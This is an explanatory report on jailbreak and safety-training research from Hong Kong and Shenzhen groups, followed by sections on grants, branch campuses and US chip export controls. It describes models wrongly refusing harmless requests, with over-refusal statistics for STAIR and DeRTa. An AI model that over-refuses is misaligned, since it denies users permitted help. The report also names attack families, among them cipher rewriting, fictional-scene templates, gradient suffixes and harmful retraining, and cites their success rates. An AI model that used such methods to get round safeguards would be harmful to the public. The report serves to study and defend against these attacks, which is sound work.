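The method can also train a model to reply more gently where a refusal would be wrong. For example, a person who hints at self-harm needs support, which a filter cannot give because it can only block. After training on 524 examples about self-harm, the model gave supportive answers even when the request came inside a jailbreak. Two judge models rated its replies better than a flat refusal in 88% to 95% of comparisons.

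Training on 500 examples gave safety close to that of the full set, so a small developer could afford the method. The method slows answers to ordinary questions. With it, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model took 77 seconds instead of 58 to answer 500 mathematics problems. The model handled harmful requests faster, in 46 seconds instead of 177, because refusals are short and a jailbroken model tends to write at length. Adding 1,000 ordinary examples taught the model to skip the check on everyday questions, which cut the time for the mathematics problems to 62 seconds but made the model slightly less safe.

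The drafts may contain harmful content that the final answer withholds. A company can strip them from its replies, but anyone who runs an open copy of the model can read them. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is safe, the drafts averaged 0.79 overall and 0.62 for plain harmful requests. Reinforcement learning raised the overall average to 0.995.

That improvement also weakens the original argument for the method. Cao and colleagues justify drafting by arguing that a harmful answer exposes a disguised request. If the drafts are already safe, the model must have detected the harm before or while drafting, so checking the drafts adds little.

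Another comparison suggests that most of the protection comes from teaching the model to apply a policy, and that the draft adds a little more. The team built their own version of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which a model reasons about the safety rules without drafting an answer. A model trained this way on the same requests let through 10.0% of attacks of two kinds, compared with 6.7% for answer-then-check.

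### Whether reasoning changes the decision

Answer-then-check assumes that a model's written reasoning affects its decision. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this assumption at Princeton on four open reasoning models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Allen Institute. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Its balanced accuracy in predicting whether the model would end up refusing was 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

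The rest of the reasoning had little effect on the answer. When the researchers kept the first 20% of a model's reasoning and generated several endings from there, the endings rarely differed in whether the model refused. Some reasoning swung between refusing and complying, but 71% to 92% of these swings had no significant effect on the answer. Turning reasoning on changed the outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

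Ri and colleagues point out that an early decision is not a fault in itself, since many requests are obviously harmful or obviously fine. Their more serious finding is that none of the six methods they tested for teaching safer reasoning reliably reduced both compliance with harmful prompts and wrongful refusals. On Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, STAIR cut compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 53.8% but raised wrongful refusals from 6.0% to 45.3%. Cao and colleagues had also found that STAIR refused far too often.

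The Princeton team did not test answer-then-check, which differs from free reasoning because the model has to commit to an answer before judging it. Cao's team ran one relevant experiment, using an attack that supplied an empty draft in advance so that the model had nothing to check. Average attack success rose only from 3.7% to 7.4%, which suggests that the decision usually did not depend on the draft. On requests that PAIR had disguised, it rose from 10.2% to 21.7%. The draft seems to matter for well-disguised requests, as intended, and much less for the rest.

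The Princeton results also suggest caution about the very low rates in the table. Ri's team left out the standard sets of harmful prompts because current models already score almost perfectly on them, and answer-then-check has its best results on sets of that kind. Both studies used small models, with at most 20 billion parameters at Princeton and eight billion in Cao's main tests.

### Refusal deeper in the answer

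The diagnosis of shallow safety training has held up well. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports DeRTa's premise that a model has more evidence of harm as a harmful answer proceeds. The study inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the model's internal state there. That state separated harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly the deeper the marker was inserted. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. Together with the Princeton results, this suggests that models often detect the harm in what they are writing but do not act on it unless something prompts them to.

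DeRTa's second term trains the model to predict "sorry" at every position in a harmful answer, and later methods have pursued the same aim in other ways. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a staged form of preference training without such a term. It measures how strongly the training makes harmful words less likely at each position. Between the twentieth and hundredth tokens, this effect averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard direct preference optimisation. The resulting models also resisted attacks that write the opening of the answer for them.

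Outside researchers have scrutinised the remedies from Shenzhen and Hong Kong less than the diagnosis. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which is about safe code generation, still cites DeRTa as the answer to refusal position bias. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites answer-then-check among training methods but compares its own defence only with seven others that need no retraining. Independent tests of DeRTa would be most useful on its two weak points, code and over-refusal.

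*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) deals with attacks on the internal signal that triggers a refusal, and argues that refusal must hold across a model's layers as well as throughout its answer. Someone with a model's weights can try to suppress that signal directly. If they succeed, training the model to refuse at every point in an answer may not help.

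## Who pays for the research and who co-authors it

Chentao Cao developed answer-then-check at ByteDance while he was a member of Bo Han's group at HKBU. Han lists the resulting paper among the results of a grant from Hong Kong's Research Grants Council (RGC). The main tests used an open model from Meta.

An author's affiliation shows where that person works or studies, and an acknowledged grant shows who supplied at least part of the money. The models tested and the computers that run them may come from other organizations. A company does not become a research partner by selling access to its model. OpenAI, for example, made the main models in the CipherChat study, but none of the authors worked there.

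### Hong Kong's public grants

The RGC's main schemes are open to staff of eight publicly funded universities, including CUHK, HKUST and HKBU. Researchers at CUHK-Shenzhen and SUSTech apply to mainland funders, mainly the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC). The table gives the size of the main grants. HK$1 million is about US$130,000, and RMB 1 million is about US$140,000.

| Scheme | Who may lead a project | Money per project |
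|---|---|---|
| RGC General Research Fund | A full-time academic in Hong Kong | Normally up to HK$1.2 million in engineering |
| RGC Early Career Scheme | A junior academic in Hong Kong | About HK$680,000 on average |
| RGC collaborative project grant | An academic in Hong Kong, with a team | HK$2 million to HK$10 million |
| RGC young collaborative grant | An early-career academic in Hong Kong, with a team | HK$2 million to HK$5 million |
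| NSFC–RGC joint project | One academic on each side of the border | Up to HK$1.25 million and RMB 1 million |
| NSFC–RGC larger project | One team on each side of the border | Up to HK$3.6 million and RMB 3 million |
| NSFC young scientist awards | A young academic on the mainland or in Hong Kong | RMB 300,000 to RMB 4 million |

The General Research Fund covers every discipline. In June 2026, according to the University Grants Committee's *Research Grants Council announces funding results of General Research Fund*, the council approved 1,277 of 4,215 applications to the fund (about 30%) and awarded around HK$1.04 billion. The average project received a little over HK$800,000. Under the Early Career Scheme, the council approved 206 of 617 applications and awarded roughly HK$140 million.

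According to CUHK's guide to the General Research Fund (GRF), a project leader must have a full-time post, spend at least 80% of their time on degree-level work and draw their whole salary from the university. Anyone with income from a paid appointment elsewhere is ineligible, so a professor on a company's payroll could not lead a project. The rule does not cover students, who can take internships at companies such as Tencent, or co-investigators, so a mainland or foreign academic can join a project that someone in Hong Kong leads.

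Reviewers give most weight to academic quality, but they also consider whether the work could have social or economic uses and whether other funders might pay for it. The RGC considers that some subjects attract more private money than others, which could count against a proposal in AI. Grants can pay for staff, equipment, computing time, software licences and datasets, which covers most of what a jailbreak experiment needs. They can also pay for research outsourced outside Hong Kong.

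The Collaborative Research Fund supports larger projects by teams from different disciplines and universities. CUHK's October 2024 notice to departments, *RGC Collaborative Research Fund (CRF) 2025/26*, gives the ranges in the table and states that universities must pay half the cost of any equipment. According to the notice, the fund's budget doubled in five years to HK$280 million in 2024/25. From 2025/26, the RGC reserved HK$50 million a year of the budget for early-career researchers. CUHK also offered its own grant winners up to HK$500,000 in matching money and three extra places for research students.

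Han's grant, C2005-24Y, is one of these early-career awards and is worth over HK$4 million, according to HKBU's *Dr Han Bo attains Young Collaborative Research Grant (YCRG)*. It is titled "Towards Trustworthy Foundation Models under Imperfect Scenarios", and its four aims are robustness, safety, fairness and reliability. Han lists 22 papers under it. Judging by their titles, only two are mainly about jailbreaks, one on why attacks transfer between models and the other on answer-then-check. The HK$4 million would therefore greatly overstate what the RGC spent on jailbreak research at HKBU.

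The RGC seems to pay for this kind of work mostly as part of wider projects on trustworthy AI. Xiangyu Zhao of City University of Hong Kong (CityU) leads another collaborative grant, which began in June 2025 and covers truthfulness, fairness and privacy in language models. CityU's *Trustworthy Large Language Models* lists Irwin King of CUHK among the co-investigators. Because grant titles are broad, it is hard to total what Hong Kong spends on AI safety, let alone on jailbreak research.

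### Money for technology

The Innovation and Technology Commission, the government body that runs the Innovation and Technology Fund (ITF), looks for commercial results. In April 2026 it awarded more than HK$1 billion to 24 projects under the RAISe+ scheme, according to the government news service's *24 tech research projects funded* (2026). That is an average of over HK$40 million per project, about 50 times the average General Research Fund grant. The projects' fields included AI, robotics, medicine, new materials and energy.

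Public schemes for applied research often ask industry to contribute. One Hong Kong programme with a July 2026 deadline requires a minimum industry share of 10% for some projects and 50% for others, according to the grants site fundsforNGOs. A company that pays at least half owns the resulting intellectual property. These terms are much better suited to developing a guardrail that a company could sell than to writing a paper on how to break someone else's chatbot.

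InnoHK, another government programme, funds research centres, including the HKUST-led HKGAI and the Centre for Perceptual and Interactive Intelligence (CPII), which CUHK set up in 2020 to work on computer vision, speech, language and automated design. Academics seconded to either of InnoHK's two clusters at the Hong Kong Science Park can still apply to the General Research Fund, so a professor may have support from both.

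### Grants across the border

The NSFC and the RGC jointly fund projects that have one team in Hong Kong and one on the mainland. According to NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC-RGC (Hong Kong) Joint Research Program* (2025), the latest call planned for about 50 ordinary projects, ten larger ones and ten for young researchers, all running for four years from January 2027. A mainland applicant must hold a senior academic post and have led an NSFC project lasting at least three years. Information science is one of the priority fields. The two funders review each proposal separately and then hold a joint meeting, so a proposal needs support from both.

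In NSFC–RGC joint projects, the NSFC grant may be spent only on the mainland and the RGC grant only in Hong Kong, according to the NSFC's *2026 Guidelines for NSFC–RGC Joint Research Projects* (2025). A professor in Shenzhen could not, for example, use the NSFC grant to buy a server for a partner in Hong Kong. In a separate technology scheme, the Ministry of Science and Technology funds the mainland applicants and Hong Kong's government funds the Hong Kong applicants, and the work must be done in both places, according to *Tech funding scheme opens* (2025). The scheme's 2025 topics were technology for older people and low-altitude aircraft.

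According to CUHK's *NSFC/RGC Joint Research Scheme*, the RGC will disqualify a joint bid that pairs a Hong Kong university with a mainland institution the university established and operates, such as CUHK with CUHK-Shenzhen. Michael Lyu at CUHK and Pinjia He at CUHK-Shenzhen co-wrote the MTTM paper on content filters, but the rule bars them from leading a joint project together. Pinjia He could apply with someone at HKUST or HKBU instead. The rule is presumably meant to stop a university from counting work with its own branch as collaboration.

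In December 2025, CUHK (2025) announced 11 joint projects and one larger one under the scheme. Two of the winners, Patrick Lee and Xu Qiang, work in the Department of Computer Science and Engineering, as does Lyu. Their grants show that the department's researchers can get money from the scheme, but not that the scheme has paid for jailbreak research.

The NSFC also makes awards to individual young scientists in Hong Kong. The University of Hong Kong reports that its staff won five awards of up to RMB 4 million, eight of RMB 2 million and seven of RMB 300,000 in 2025. The two larger types replaced the funds for "distinguished" and "excellent" young scholars. The joint scheme's ban on spending mainland money in Hong Kong may not apply to these awards, because the winners work in Hong Kong and there is no second funder to pay for their research there.

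In its 2026 guide, the NSFC opened one type of grant for research groups to staff of eligible institutions in Hong Kong and Macau, the mainland news site Huanqiu reported in *Seven Reforms Launched*. Under the NSFC's *Application Rules* for 2026, applicants for ordinary grants need experience of basic research and either a doctorate, a senior academic title or two recommendations from senior colleagues. They normally apply through an institution registered with the foundation.

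Shenzhen has its own grants, which tie researchers closely to the city. *Formal Review Points for Youth Projects*, the 2026 rules from the city's science and technology agency (Shenzhen STIC), requires the institution to be registered in Shenzhen or in a nearby special cooperation zone. The applicant must be a full-time researcher there and promise to spend an average of at least nine months a year at the institution. The age limits for the top two categories are 41 and 34 for men and 44 and 36 for women. Guanhua Chen at SUSTech and He at CUHK-Shenzhen work at eligible institutions. A professor based in Hong Kong would not meet the residence requirement.

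Hong Kong universities can still set up institutes in Shenzhen, but the conditions on individual applicants continue to apply. HKUST's institute in the city's Futian district circulates mainland grant calls to researchers. HKUST's June bulletin, *Research Project Opportunities* (2026), included Shenzhen's basic research grants and an NSFC call for work on how AI affects the economy and society.

### Authors and funders of the main papers

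The table shows who worked on nine of the main papers and which grants are known. A dash under grants means the funder is unconfirmed, so the work may still have been funded.

| Paper | Universities | Companies with authors | Foreign partners | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CipherChat (2023) | CUHK-Shenzhen, CUHK | Tencent | None | – |
| XSafety (2023) | CUHK | Tencent | None | – |
| Self-reminders (2023) | HKUST, two mainland universities | Microsoft Research Asia, Sony AI | Microsoft (American), Sony (Japanese) | – |
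| DeepInception (2023) | HKBU, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, University of Sydney | None | University of Sydney | – |
| SeqAR (2024) | SUSTech, Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, CUHK | Ant Group | None | – |
| Decoupled refusal training (2024) | CUHK-Shenzhen, CUHK | Tencent | None | – |
| GuidedBench (2025) | HKUST, Lingnan University | None | None | – |
| Guardrail review (2026) | Mainly HKUST, with Lingnan University | None | None among the authors | RGC C6015-23G, HSBC, Lingnan University |
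| Answer-then-check (2026) | HKBU | ByteDance | None | RGC C2005-24Y |

Six of the nine papers have authors at companies, and three of those have authors at Tencent. Many of these ties come through students. The student interns who worked on CipherChat, for example, were working for Tencent while studying at a university. An internship can bring supervision, pay and computing power, but readers can't tell from an author's affiliation which of these the company provided.

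Company authors raise the question of whether the work favours their employer. The Tencent papers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, but none of Tencent's own, so Tencent had little to lose by publishing the results. The choice of models also has an innocent explanation, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the leading chatbots in 2023 and any researcher would have chosen them. Either way, readers learn more from these papers about the weaknesses of American models than about Tencent's products.

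Microsoft had a more direct interest in the self-reminder study, because it was a major investor in OpenAI and the paper reported an easy way to make ChatGPT safer. But the results do not look like advertising, since the team also reported an attack that the reminder barely weakened.

The guardrail review is the only paper in the table with a full funding statement to compare with its authors. Wang, Ji and colleagues state that an RGC collaborative grant and an HSBC research fund supported the HKUST authors, and that Lingnan University partly supported Daoyuan Wu. HSBC is a likely user of guardrails, because customers might try to manipulate its chatbot, so it would gain little from a flattering result for one product. The stronger reason for caution is that most of the authors were also reviewing their own guardrail, SelfDefend.

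Studies can also depend heavily on a third group, the companies that supply the models. Yuan and colleagues needed OpenAI's GPT-4 for CipherChat, both as a target and as a judge of the answers. Researchers can run an open model such as Llama on their own machines, but the owner of a closed model can change it or cut off access even when a grant covers the computing costs.

### Western and Japanese partners

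Han's group has the widest documented range of foreign contacts. His page for the RGC grant lists collaborators at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, and campuses of the universities of Texas and California. Others are at universities in Montreal, Sydney, Melbourne and Tokyo, the Mila AI institute in Quebec, and Japan's RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project. The corporate collaborators are at Microsoft Research, Intel, ByteDance and Tencent.

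The list covers the whole project, so it does not show that all these institutions work on jailbreaks. The Research Grants Council's (RGC) rules may explain why so many foreign names are listed as "collaborators". For the young-researcher grant, early-career co-leaders must be on the academic staff of a publicly funded Hong Kong university, according to CUHK's *Research Grants Council (RGC)* page. Colleagues in Stanford or Tokyo can take part without managing the grant money.

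In April 2026, CUHK's CPII, which the Hong Kong government founded through InnoHK, signed an agreement with Corvinus University of Budapest on making AI systems safer and more reliable. Hungary's National Research, Development and Innovation Office is funding the work, according to The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. CPII's director, Helen Meng, said the project aimed at AI that is more precise, explainable and provable. Jailbreak research, by contrast, usually looks for failures by trying prompts and does not try to prove that a system will behave safely.

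CUHK has smaller funds with other European partners. Its fund with the Hungarian Research Network (HUN-REN) offers up to HK$150,000 per project, half from each side, for up to five projects in 2026, according to HUN-REN's *A new research grant program is being launched*. CUHK's joint fund with University College London (UCL) invited proposals from all fields by June 2026, according to UCL. Grants of this size might pay for visits and a pilot study, but they are too small to support a research group.

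### Restrictions on working together

Most of the documented restrictions concern funding and who may apply, and many come from the mainland side. Under the NSFC–RGC call, an employee of a Hong Kong university cannot apply through a mainland institution. Nobody may apply or take part as both a domestic and an overseas researcher, and anyone who already leads an international or regional cooperation project cannot lead another under the scheme. These rules would matter most to academics with posts in both cities. They do not stop researchers from writing a paper together without a joint grant, and several of the papers in the table have co-authors in both Hong Kong and the mainland.

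On the Western side, the clearest evidence comes from a fund for joint projects between HKUST and the University of St Andrews in Scotland. HKUST's 2027 guidelines require applicants to confirm that they have read, or will read, St Andrews' "Trusted Research" guidance and have completed its online tool, including any steps the tool requires. Trusted Research is the British government's name for advice on protecting research from hostile states. The requirement adds a security check but does not bar work with Hong Kong.

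There is much less evidence of American or Japanese restrictions on this field. Han's page includes papers from 2026 and still lists partners in both countries, so contact has continued. But a list of collaborators cannot show how many researchers abroad decided that a project with Hong Kong or Shenzhen would involve too much paperwork or risk.

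## Branch campuses on the mainland

CUHK-Shenzhen is legally a separate mainland university, which CUHK founded with a mainland partner, though people often call it a branch campus. HKUST's campus in Guangzhou, HKUST(GZ), has the same legal form. This affects who runs the two campuses, who pays for their research and how to count their papers. The RGC will not fund a joint project between CUHK and CUHK-Shenzhen because CUHK set up CUHK-Shenzhen.

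### The law on jointly run schools

Under the State Council's *Regulations on Chinese-Foreign Cooperation in Running Schools* (2003), a foreign institution needs a Chinese partner to open a school for Chinese students. Officials handle partners from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan "with reference to" the same rules. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a 2023 exception lets eligible overseas universities open schools in Hainan's free trade port without a Chinese partner. The Hong Kong universities' campuses are in neighbouring Guangdong province, where the partner requirement still applies.

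The regulations set several conditions:

- The school is normally a legal person, which means that it can own property, sign contracts and employ people in its own name. A joint institute with an existing Chinese university may do without this status.
- Chinese members hold at least half the seats on its governing board.
- Its president is a Chinese national who lives in China.
- It teaches courses on the constitution, the law, civic ethics and basic facts about China.

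The State Council, China's cabinet, wrote these conditions with foreign partners in mind, and some fit Hong Kong awkwardly. Most people in Hong Kong are Chinese nationals, so the rule about the board presumably refers to members from the mainland side. Officials also seem to apply the rules flexibly, since CUHK-Shenzhen teaches almost everything in English even though the regulations make standard Chinese the basic language of teaching.

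### Who runs the campuses and awards the degrees

According to CUHK's announcement of the founding agreements, the head of CUHK chairs CUHK-Shenzhen's governing board and has a casting vote. If the mainland side holds exactly half the seats, CUHK can win a tie with that vote. A separate president manages the campus under the board. CUHK's Senate approves the courses, and graduates receive CUHK degrees along with a mainland graduation certificate. In 2017 a group of CUHK alumni in Hong Kong complained that the certificates from the two campuses looked too similar.

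HKUST(GZ) also has a governing board and a president who answers to it. The campus operates under mainland law and must also not breach the Hong Kong ordinance that governs HKUST, according to HKUST(GZ)'s *governance of the university*. The Guangzhou city government supports the campus. The Guangdong provincial government manages it, according to HKUST(GZ)'s *University Introduction*. HKUST awards the master's and doctoral degrees. Bachelor's graduates receive one degree certificate from HKUST(GZ) and another from HKUST.

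SUSTech has no parent in Hong Kong. The table compares it with the two branches.

| | CUHK-Shenzhen | HKUST(GZ) | SUSTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2014 | 2022 | 2010 |
| Founders | CUHK and Shenzhen University | HKUST and Guangzhou University | Shenzhen city government |
| Who leads it | Governing board, chaired by CUHK's head | Governing board | Communist Party committee, as at other mainland public universities |
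| Who awards degrees | CUHK | HKUST, and HKUST(GZ) as well for bachelor's degrees | SUSTech |
| Students | Over 12,000 (April 2026) | About 3,700 (before the 2026 intake) | Over 10,000 (2022) |

CUHK-Shenzhen now has more than the 11,000 students its founders planned for. HKUST(GZ) is still small and mainly trains postgraduates. It had about 1,000 undergraduates in June 2026, and the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News reported that 532 more started that September.

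HKBU and Beijing Normal University opened a joint college in Zhuhai in 2005. It is now called Beijing Normal–Hong Kong Baptist University (BNBU). Bo Han's group works at HKBU in Hong Kong, and none of the main jailbreak papers from the region has an author in Zhuhai. City University of Hong Kong opened a campus in Dongguan with Dongguan University of Technology in 2024.

### Money and internet access

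According to CUHK, its Shenzhen campus receives no subsidy from the Hong Kong campus and is funded mainly by tuition fees, donations, research grants and subsidies from the Shenzhen government. Academics at CUHK-Shenzhen compete for mainland grants, as those at SUSTech do. Because both universities depend on the same city and the same national funders, the main practical differences between them are the degrees they award and their governing boards.

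The branch campuses are behind China's internet filters, which block Google, Wikipedia and many other foreign sites. CUHK's Hong Kong campus, about 30 kilometres from CUHK-Shenzhen, has no such filters. The regulations on jointly run schools do not exempt the branches from the filters. Some mainland campuses arrange international connections with wider access, so the sites a researcher can open depend on the campus.

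### AI and safety research at the two branches

CUHK-Shenzhen has had a School of Data Science since 2017 and a School of Artificial Intelligence since 2025. Its best-known safety papers come from a small network of collaborators in and around Shenzhen. Pinjia He's group in the School of Data Science worked on *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, the paper on decoupled refusal training, with Tencent AI Lab, CUHK and the separate Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data.

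AI is one of HKUST(GZ)'s 16 "thrusts", its equivalent of departments. According to HKUST(GZ)'s *Postgraduate Programs 2027-28* (2026), the AI Thrust has 21 core academics and 519 students, 224 of them doctoral. Its research areas include trustworthy AI, which covers safety, robustness and privacy. One of its seven joint laboratories with outside partners, the one with Yunshan Lab, works on the security of large models. The others cover subjects such as AI lessons for children and peptide drug design, so security is a small part of the thrust's work with industry.

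HKUST(GZ)'s most visible contribution to jailbreak research is the 2024 survey by Yi and colleagues. Three of the eight authors, including two of the three joint first authors, were at HKUST(GZ). The other five, including the corresponding author, were at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Unlike the CUHK-Shenzhen papers, the survey involved no company, although a survey also needs far less computing power than an experiment.

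The survey divides attacks into black-box and white-box, and defences into prompt-level and model-level. Several projects from Hong Kong and Shenzhen fit these categories.

| Family | Category in the survey | Example from Hong Kong or Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box attack | Placing a request in a template, such as a fictional scene | DeepInception |
| Black-box attack | Rewriting a request in another language or code | CipherChat |
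| Black-box attack | Using a second model to write the attack | SeqAR |
| Prompt-level defence | Adding safety instructions | Self-reminders |
| Model-level defence | Training on safety examples | Decoupled refusal training |
| Model-level defence | Analysing gradients | GradSafe |

The white-box attacks use a model's gradients, use the probabilities it gives to possible next words, or retrain it.

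The survey is useful for comparing the weaknesses of these methods. Early gradient-based attacks added nonsense strings to a request, which a filter for improbable text can easily catch. Later methods wrote readable text, but one of them, AutoDAN, reached a success rate of only 35% at best on Llama 2. Attacks that manipulate a model's output probabilities can force it to choose unlikely words, and its answers may then stop making sense. Retraining was the most effective of the three. Even retraining on mostly harmless data weakened a model's safety training, which matters to any company that adapts an open model for its customers.

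The division of defences is less clear. Yi and colleagues say that it depends on whether a defence modifies the protected model, but their model-level family includes GradSafe and the use of a second model to filter answers, neither of which changes the protected model's weights. The later guardrail review from HKUST avoids this problem by recording separately when a defence acts and what access it needs.

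The survey also includes a diagram linking each defence to the attacks it counters. The links are based on experiments in other papers, so a link means only that the defence worked against that attack at least once.

### How merging a branch changes the count

Anyone measuring Hong Kong's research output has to decide whether to count a branch's papers as its parent's, and the universities' own usage does not settle this. CUHK's *The Chinese University of Hong Kong (Shenzhen)* describes "one brand, two campuses", while a CUHK office that coordinates the two calls them "both universities". HKUST awards doctorates to students in Guangzhou, but HKUST (2026) excludes them from its total of 21,985 students.

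The paper on decoupled refusal training, which has four affiliations, shows how merging a branch campus with its parent university affects the count. In the table, each paper gets one point, divided equally among its institutions, and a merged branch is counted under CUHK's address in Hong Kong.

| Method | CUHK | CUHK-Shenzhen | Tencent | Institute of Big Data | Hong Kong's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
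| Branch counted separately | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 25% |
| Branch merged before dividing the point | 1/3 | – | 1/3 | 1/3 | 33% |
| Branch merged after dividing the point | 1/2 | – | 1/4 | 1/4 | 50% |

Hong Kong's share doubles between the top and bottom rows, although the same people did the same work. A simple count of papers doesn't show this increase, because CUHK gets one paper by every method. Only CUHK-Shenzhen's total changes, from one to zero.

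The jailbreak survey lists only Tsinghua and HKUST(GZ) as affiliations, so it counts as an HKUST paper only if the branch is merged with the main campus. Merging them credits Hong Kong with a paper that has no author at a Hong Kong address.

The affiliation printed on a paper is the most reliable way to tell which campus it came from. Email addresses also help, since those at CUHK-Shenzhen end in cuhk.edu.cn and those at CUHK end in cuhk.edu.hk. A researcher's degree is a poor guide, because someone who did their whole doctorate in Guangzhou will list it as a doctorate from HKUST.

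### Whether branches widen Hong Kong's research base

HKUST's Guangzhou campus, HKUST(GZ), adds many doctoral students who could do jailbreak research. Many of the jailbreak papers had doctoral students as first authors. The Information Hub at HKUST(GZ), which contains the AI Thrust and three other thrusts, had 698 doctoral students in June 2026. HKUST's whole engineering school in Hong Kong had 1,687 that September, a figure that excludes the Guangzhou students.

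Branches also bring in money that Hong Kong does not have to provide. The AI Thrust reports 55 government-funded projects, and 50 industry projects worth over RMB 61 million between 2022 and 2025, or about RMB 1.2 million each. The Standard's *HKUST zeroes in on emerging tech skills at med school* describes HKUST's strategy, in which the main campus concentrates on frontier research while HKUST(GZ) and other mainland sites help expand that research and bring it to industry.

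The opposing argument is that the extra people and money belong to the mainland system. A branch owns its assets, and CUHK-Shenzhen spends its operating funds only on its own campus. Under the State Council's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Sino-foreign Cooperative Education* (2019), jointly run schools are part of the Chinese education system and are expected to train people for "the socialist construction cause of China". HKUST(GZ) (2026) says it designs its programmes around national strategic needs. It offered 450 undergraduate places that year to mainland students, who enter through the national college entrance exam.

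CUHK-Shenzhen aligns its research with the city's list of favoured industries. In its 2024 work report, Guangzhou's government called for an innovation zone around HKUST(GZ), which houses more than 120 registered companies, according to China Daily (2026). These local government priorities, like the terms of Hong Kong's applied-research grants, may suit commercial products better than jailbreak studies.

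The case for widening has better evidence in this field so far. CUHK-Shenzhen produced the cipher study and decoupled refusal training with co-authors at CUHK, and both are open research about the weaknesses of widely used models. The other case rests mostly on regulations and official statements of purpose, which show what governments want from the branches but not how researchers choose their topics.

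A strong mainland branch does not automatically strengthen research in Hong Kong. The cipher study strengthened it because people at CUHK took part, whereas the survey from Guangzhou and Beijing did not involve HKUST's Hong Kong campus in the same way. HKUST and HKUST(GZ) have since launched a joint funding programme. The number of papers with authors on both campuses would measure its success better than the two campuses' total number of papers.

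## Access to chips and to American models

Hong Kong and Shenzhen have different laws, funders and internet connections, but the United States applies the same export controls on advanced chips to both. OpenAI and Anthropic also leave both cities off the lists of places they serve. The export controls limit the machines that jailbreak researchers there can use, and the companies' restrictions limit the models they can test.

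### Export control and Hong Kong's change of status

An export control is a rule that certain goods may go to certain destinations only with government permission. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and a chart of destinations. If an item and its destination together require a licence, the seller must apply for one, and the bureau may refuse. The rules still apply after the goods leave the country, so a dealer elsewhere who resells a controlled American chip to Hong Kong may also need a licence. Sellers who meet the conditions of a licence exception don't have to apply.

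Until 2020, Hong Kong had its own entry on the chart, with easier terms than the mainland. In May that year Beijing announced plans for a national security law for the city, and the US Secretary of State told Congress that Hong Kong no longer merited separate treatment. From 30 June, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to the Export Administration Regulations* (2020) withdrew every licence exception for sellers to Hong Kong that was more generous than those for the mainland. After an executive order from President Trump in July, the bureau deleted Hong Kong's entry from the chart in December. In *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020), it cited the growing risk that buyers would divert sensitive technology to the mainland.

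The December rule moved Hong Kong from the first tier of destinations for powerful computers to the third, where China already was. It also put the city in Country Group D:5, the list of places under an American arms embargo. A few rules still differ from those for the mainland because Hong Kong has its own customs service. For example, exporters to the city do not need the end-user statement that Beijing issues for some mainland buyers.

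### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced controls on advanced computing chips bound for China. They covered Hong Kong automatically because of earlier rule changes that were not about AI. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, then released the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips to stay within the limits. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules, and from November 2023 the H800 needed a licence too. Universities in Hong Kong and Shenzhen thus had about a year in which they could still buy chips close to the best available.

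The 2023 rule also requires a licence for chips going to any country if they are for an organisation with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The status of this requirement became unclear after Washington dropped the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that would have controlled chips worldwide and the weights of some closed models. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied, which the law firm Crowell & Moring describes as closing an ambiguity. A server that a Hong Kong university installed in Singapore would presumably need a licence, just like one on its own campus.

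In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also loosened the rule on some chips for China and Macau, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The screening requirement could be awkward for a university, where students and outside collaborators often log in to a shared cluster from elsewhere.

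Until late 2026, renting chips abroad was the simplest way around a shortage. If a customer in Shenzhen sends work over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia that owns the chips, no chip crosses the Chinese border. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

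A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts access to US AI chips. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies based in D:5 countries or Macau more computing than about 750 H100s provide. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Secretary considers the risk of diversion in these five countries higher than normal.

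A safety group would rarely rent close to 750 chips. However, the limit seems to apply to the total a data centre provides to all such customers, so an operator near the limit might turn away a small one. It is also unclear whether a university counts as a company under the rule.

### Four kinds of access

Chip rules affect only some of the ways researchers use American technology. The table shows the situation in Hong Kong and Shenzhen at the end of 2026.

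| Kind of access | Use in jailbreak research | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Training defences, running open models | American licence needed for advanced chips |
| Renting chips in the cloud | The same, without owning a cluster | Licence needed by large data centres that serve Chinese customers |
| Downloading open weights | White-box attacks, detectors, retraining | Few in practice, since copies circulate widely |
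| Calling a commercial model | Testing attacks, judging answers | The developer's own list of supported places |

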